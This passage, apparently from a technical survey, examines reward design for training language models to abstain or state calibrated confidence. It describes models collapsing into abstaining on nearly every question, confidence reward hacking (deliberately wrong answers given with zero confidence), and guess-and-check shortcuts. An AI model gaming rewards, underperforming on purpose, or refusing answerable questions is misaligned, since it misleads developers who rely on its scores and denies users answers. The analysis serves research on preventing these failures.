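Abstention rises by 9.7 points from the third row to the fourth, and 6.1 of those points come from answers that would have been right. That is about 63% of the newly withheld answers, as expected for answers with a 0.50 to 0.75 chance of being right. The change from the second row to the third fits less well, since only about 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. These comparisons are rough because each row is a separately trained model.

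Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best. This result is unsurprising because their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, scores responses the same way as the neutral reward. If an abstention counted as half a point, the last row would score 51.6 and the neutral reward 49.2, so no abstention reward is best for every purpose.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version *Reinforced Hesitation* and train a separate model for each penalty. They tested small Qwen models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong. Those trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got fewer than 2% wrong, and they abstained on 60% to 95% of hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of easy ones.

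The trade-off was less favourable on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns below show the average score per 100 problems under two possible error penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
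| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduces wrong answers by 3.5 points and right answers by about 25 points. That is worthwhile only if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The benefit also depends on what happens after an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same model a puzzle again whenever it abstained. With up to 64 tries, the model trained with *L* = 1 raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, while abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remainder, mostly wrong answers, grew from 3% to 7%. This is a good trade for a user who wants an answer, but it weakens the threshold by giving the model repeated chances to guess, much as EAGER's open questions do for its answerer.

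### Collapse into abstention

A policy can also learn to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed amount for abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was 0, the model got 49.3% of questions right. When it was 0.05, which sets a threshold of only 5%, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

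Zhang and colleagues point out that abstaining is much easier than completing a search over several steps. Early in training, the policy probably fails most of its searches, so it earns more from a small certain reward than from a larger one it hardly ever gets. Abstaining then becomes hard to unlearn. If the policy abstains 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain an answer. In the other groups every attempt abstains, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

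Training the model first on 5,000 search records from a stronger model avoided this collapse. It then abstained on only 23.9% of questions with an abstention reward of 0.2, and on 44.1% even with a reward of 0.8.

A high penalty for errors has the same effect as a reward for abstaining. In the logic puzzles, the model trained with *L* = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. The one trained with *L* = 10 nearly did, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this fell back to 10% by step 300. With *L* = 10, a learner that is right 80% of the time loses 1.2 points per answer on average, so it scores better by abstaining until its accuracy passes 91%. It recovers only if it keeps attempting enough puzzles to reach that accuracy. A designer could therefore start with a low penalty and raise it as the policy improves.

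Collapse also happens outside reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues tested *R-Tuning*, which trains a model to copy "I don't know" for questions it failed to answer in 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the problems, although the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with TruthRL's ternary reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

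### Adjusting the reward to the question

Two methods from 2026 change the reward for abstaining from one question to the next. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the policy's own attempts to judge how hard a question is. If *p̂* is the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer, they add

1 − 2*p̂*

to the credit of every abstention in the group. With one right answer and five wrong ones, each abstention gains 0.67. With five right and one wrong, it loses 0.67.

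This adjustment comes after the program has compared the attempts. Adding it to the reward would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, which would reduce the credit for the rare right answers. In a test of that version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

Pan and colleagues' method keeps TruthRL's fixed threshold of 0.5, although they present it as an improvement on that threshold. Before the adjustment, answering beats abstaining by 2*p̂* − 1, which is zero at *p̂* = 0.5. The adjustment is also zero there, so it only strengthens the push towards answering above that point and towards abstaining below it. The gains were small. The method beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and if neither were better, it would win at least that many by chance more than a third of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run.

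Zhang and Fan's search method measures the model's success rate *p* on each question before this stage of training begins. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − *p*^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time pays 0.28 for abstaining, and one that it gets right 80% of the time pays 0.04. On these payoffs, a model that stays at its original level should abstain on questions with a success rate below about 25%. The program also lowers the reward for abstaining whenever the policy abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the policy abstains too rarely.

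This second adjustment guards directly against collapse. Without the preliminary search training, the model abstained on 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, whereas a fixed reward of 0.05 made it abstain on nearly all of them. With that training, the advantage over a fixed reward was modest. At similar abstention rates, 66.4% of its answers were right, compared with 64.9% under the fixed reward.

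### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty is hard to change after training. A separate answerer returns probabilities, so a designer can apply a new cut-off to them. But a policy trained with *L* = 1 only answers or abstains, and its output doesn't show which answers would have passed a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold therefore usually requires retraining.

Stating the penalty in the prompt is a simpler approach, but it had little effect when Mohamadi and colleagues tested it on 11 leading models of the time. Told that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and their error rates hardly changed. Training one model on several penalties, with the current one stated in each prompt, also had little effect. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with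 34 for separately trained models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt of this kind failed. The user asks for a target accuracy *t*, and the program sets the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes *t* the threshold. The earlier method divided each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the same step that can cancel Cai and colleagues' backward correction. When a group has only two different rewards, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

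Suppose six of eight attempts are right and two are wrong:

| | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit with the division: right / wrong | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| Credit without it: right / wrong | +0.5 / −1.5 | +2.5 / −7.5 |

With the division, the policy gets the same update for both targets, except in the rare groups that contained all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The same cancellation affects a fixed penalty, so this training may not produce exactly the threshold that the payoffs imply.

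Leaving out the division restores the signal, but a few strict questions can then dominate the update, because the penalty is 9 for a target of 0.9 and 99 for a target of 0.99. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raise *b* from 0 to 1 during training. At *b* = 1, a right answer gets 1 − *t* and a wrong one gets −*t*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the threshold.

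Their four-billion-parameter model did abstain more as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the 0.9 target.

The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model gets fewer than 5% of questions right if it has to answer, the accuracy of its answers was on average 38 points below the target, compared with 39 points for an ordinary model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The new model abstained much more often, but its answers were hardly more reliable. How well a threshold works depends on how accurately the policy can judge its chance of being right.

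### Rewards for stated confidence

Another way to avoid retraining is to have the policy state its confidence along with its answer, so that a program can apply any cut-off later. The reward then has to encourage honest confidence, and a badly designed one can reward the policy for giving wrong answers and stating low confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in their paper *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

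Rewards often include the *Brier score*, subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. With confidence *c*, a right answer loses (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one loses *c*². A policy that reports its true chance *p* of being right loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average. But a policy that writes "Unknown" with zero confidence loses nothing, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence matches that result.

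Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes the problem if the Brier penalty isn't too large. The average reward for an honest policy is then

*p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *k* is the weight on the Brier penalty. With *k* = 1 this equals *p*², so a better chance of being right always earns more. With *k* = 2 it equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A policy with a 30% chance would expect −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate failure.

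Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which lacked the necessary sources.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answer and Brier penalty (*k* = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answer and double Brier penalty (*k* = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
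| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the formula predicts. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but hardly changed on an easier set. A flaw in the payoffs doesn't always show up in training, so the absence of a problem on one dataset is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

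They also prove general conditions for a safe scheme. Honest confidence must earn the highest expected reward, and that reward must not fall as the chance of being right rises. As the stated confidence increases, the reward for a right answer should not fall, and the reward for a wrong answer should not rise. Schemes that meet these conditions are closely related to the ternary reward. The safe scheme with *k* = 1 is equivalent to applying a ternary reward at every threshold from 0 to 1, with more weight on the low ones. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is then equivalent to answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at the others.

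### Right answers reached by guess-and-check

Even an honest report of confidence doesn't show how the policy found its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. One model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. It had good reason to be certain, since multiplication confirms the answer. But the problem was meant to test number theory, and the model hadn't used any of the intended reasoning.

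A panel of three language models looked for such shortcuts in eleven models' solutions to hard problems, 3,528 in all, and to a set of easy problems for comparison. The panel judged whether each solution replaced an essential step with guessing or searching. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among answers marked correct, it flagged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's but only 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

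These figures are uncertain because the panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions, missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. It is also debatable whether every shortcut is a fault, since someone who only needs the six primes has no reason to object to a search. The method matters when a correct answer is supposed to show that the model can do something else, as on a benchmark or in training.

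No abstention threshold of the kind described in this section would catch these answers. A reward for correctness rewards them, and a policy that has checked its guess is right to be confident. As with elimination, the answer is correct but isn't evidence of the work the designer wanted to reward.

Training on final answers plausibly strengthens the habit, since a successful search gets the same reward as a derivation, but Ren and colleagues examined finished models and didn't test this. The shortcut rate didn't rise steadily across the successive versions they compared. It fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions. For Claude Opus, it fell to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in the newest version tested.

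Telling models to avoid shortcuts, and to abstain when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously, had mixed results. On difficult mathematics problems, the strictest instruction reduced the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3% and raised abstention from 0% to 27.3%. Correct answers without a shortcut fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, so the instruction also prevented some sound solutions. A training reward could instead use a judge that reads the working, but the model being trained might then learn to exploit the judge's errors.

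### Training without an answer key

Everything so far assumes that the program has the right answer. When it doesn't, designers sometimes have the policy answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that match it. This works well when the policy gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, because independent mistakes are spread across different answers.

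However, voting strengthens whichever answer is ahead, even if it is wrong. The table shows how often the vote is right when there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 3 votes | 15 votes | 63 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% | about 95% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | about 5% |

More votes average out random errors but can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. If a word problem leads most attempts to the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that label more certain.

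Training then reinforces the mistake. Suppose the policy answers "12" in 45% of attempts, the right answer "15" in 35%, and other numbers in the remaining 20%. If "12" becomes the label, the program rewards 45 of every 65 wrong answers (a false reward rate of 69%) and none of the right ones (a missed reward rate of 100%). *J* is therefore −0.69, and the update moves the policy away from the right answer. "12" is then more common in the next round and wins the vote more easily. Eventually all the attempts agree, every credit is zero, and nothing in the reward shows that the policy has settled on a wrong answer.

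Mohamadi and colleagues found that a vote among 16 attempts by their model without an error penalty was right on 91.05% of MATH problems, compared with 88.6% for a single attempt. If these votes were used as labels, about one problem in eleven would have a missing or wrong label. The rate would be much higher on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

A *minimum-agreement threshold* withholds all reward unless the most common answer makes up a set share of the attempts. Pan and colleagues describe a similar 2025 method by An and Xu, which groups the policy's attempts by meaning and compares each group's size with a hand-set threshold to decide which attempts to treat as correct.

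In the example above, a threshold of 75% would usually stop the program from rewarding "12", and more reliably with more attempts. With eight attempts, "12" would get the required six or more votes about 9% of the time. With 64, it would almost never get to 48. The threshold would prevent harm here, but the policy would learn nothing from the question because the right answer would go unrewarded too.

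Such a threshold, like a cut-off on an answerer's confidence, doesn't catch consistent errors. It filters out questions on which the policy's answers disagree, but a wrong answer that the policy gives 90% of the time passes easily. It also favours questions that the policy already answers consistently, which leave less room for improvement. If seven of eight attempts match the label, only one can improve.

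Agreement may also become less informative as training proceeds. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, voting over more attempts made the untrained Llama model both more accurate and more likely to abstain. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model almost never abstained, however many attempts they sampled, and voting reduced its errors only slightly. That reward was based on real answers. A reward based on the policy's own votes favours agreement even more directly, so a 75% majority late in training may be much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it was at the start.

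A designer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to calibrate the level of agreement in the same way as an answerer's score. Repeating the calibration during training, on questions the policy hasn't trained on, would show whether the threshold needs to rise or the vote is no longer fit to use as a label.
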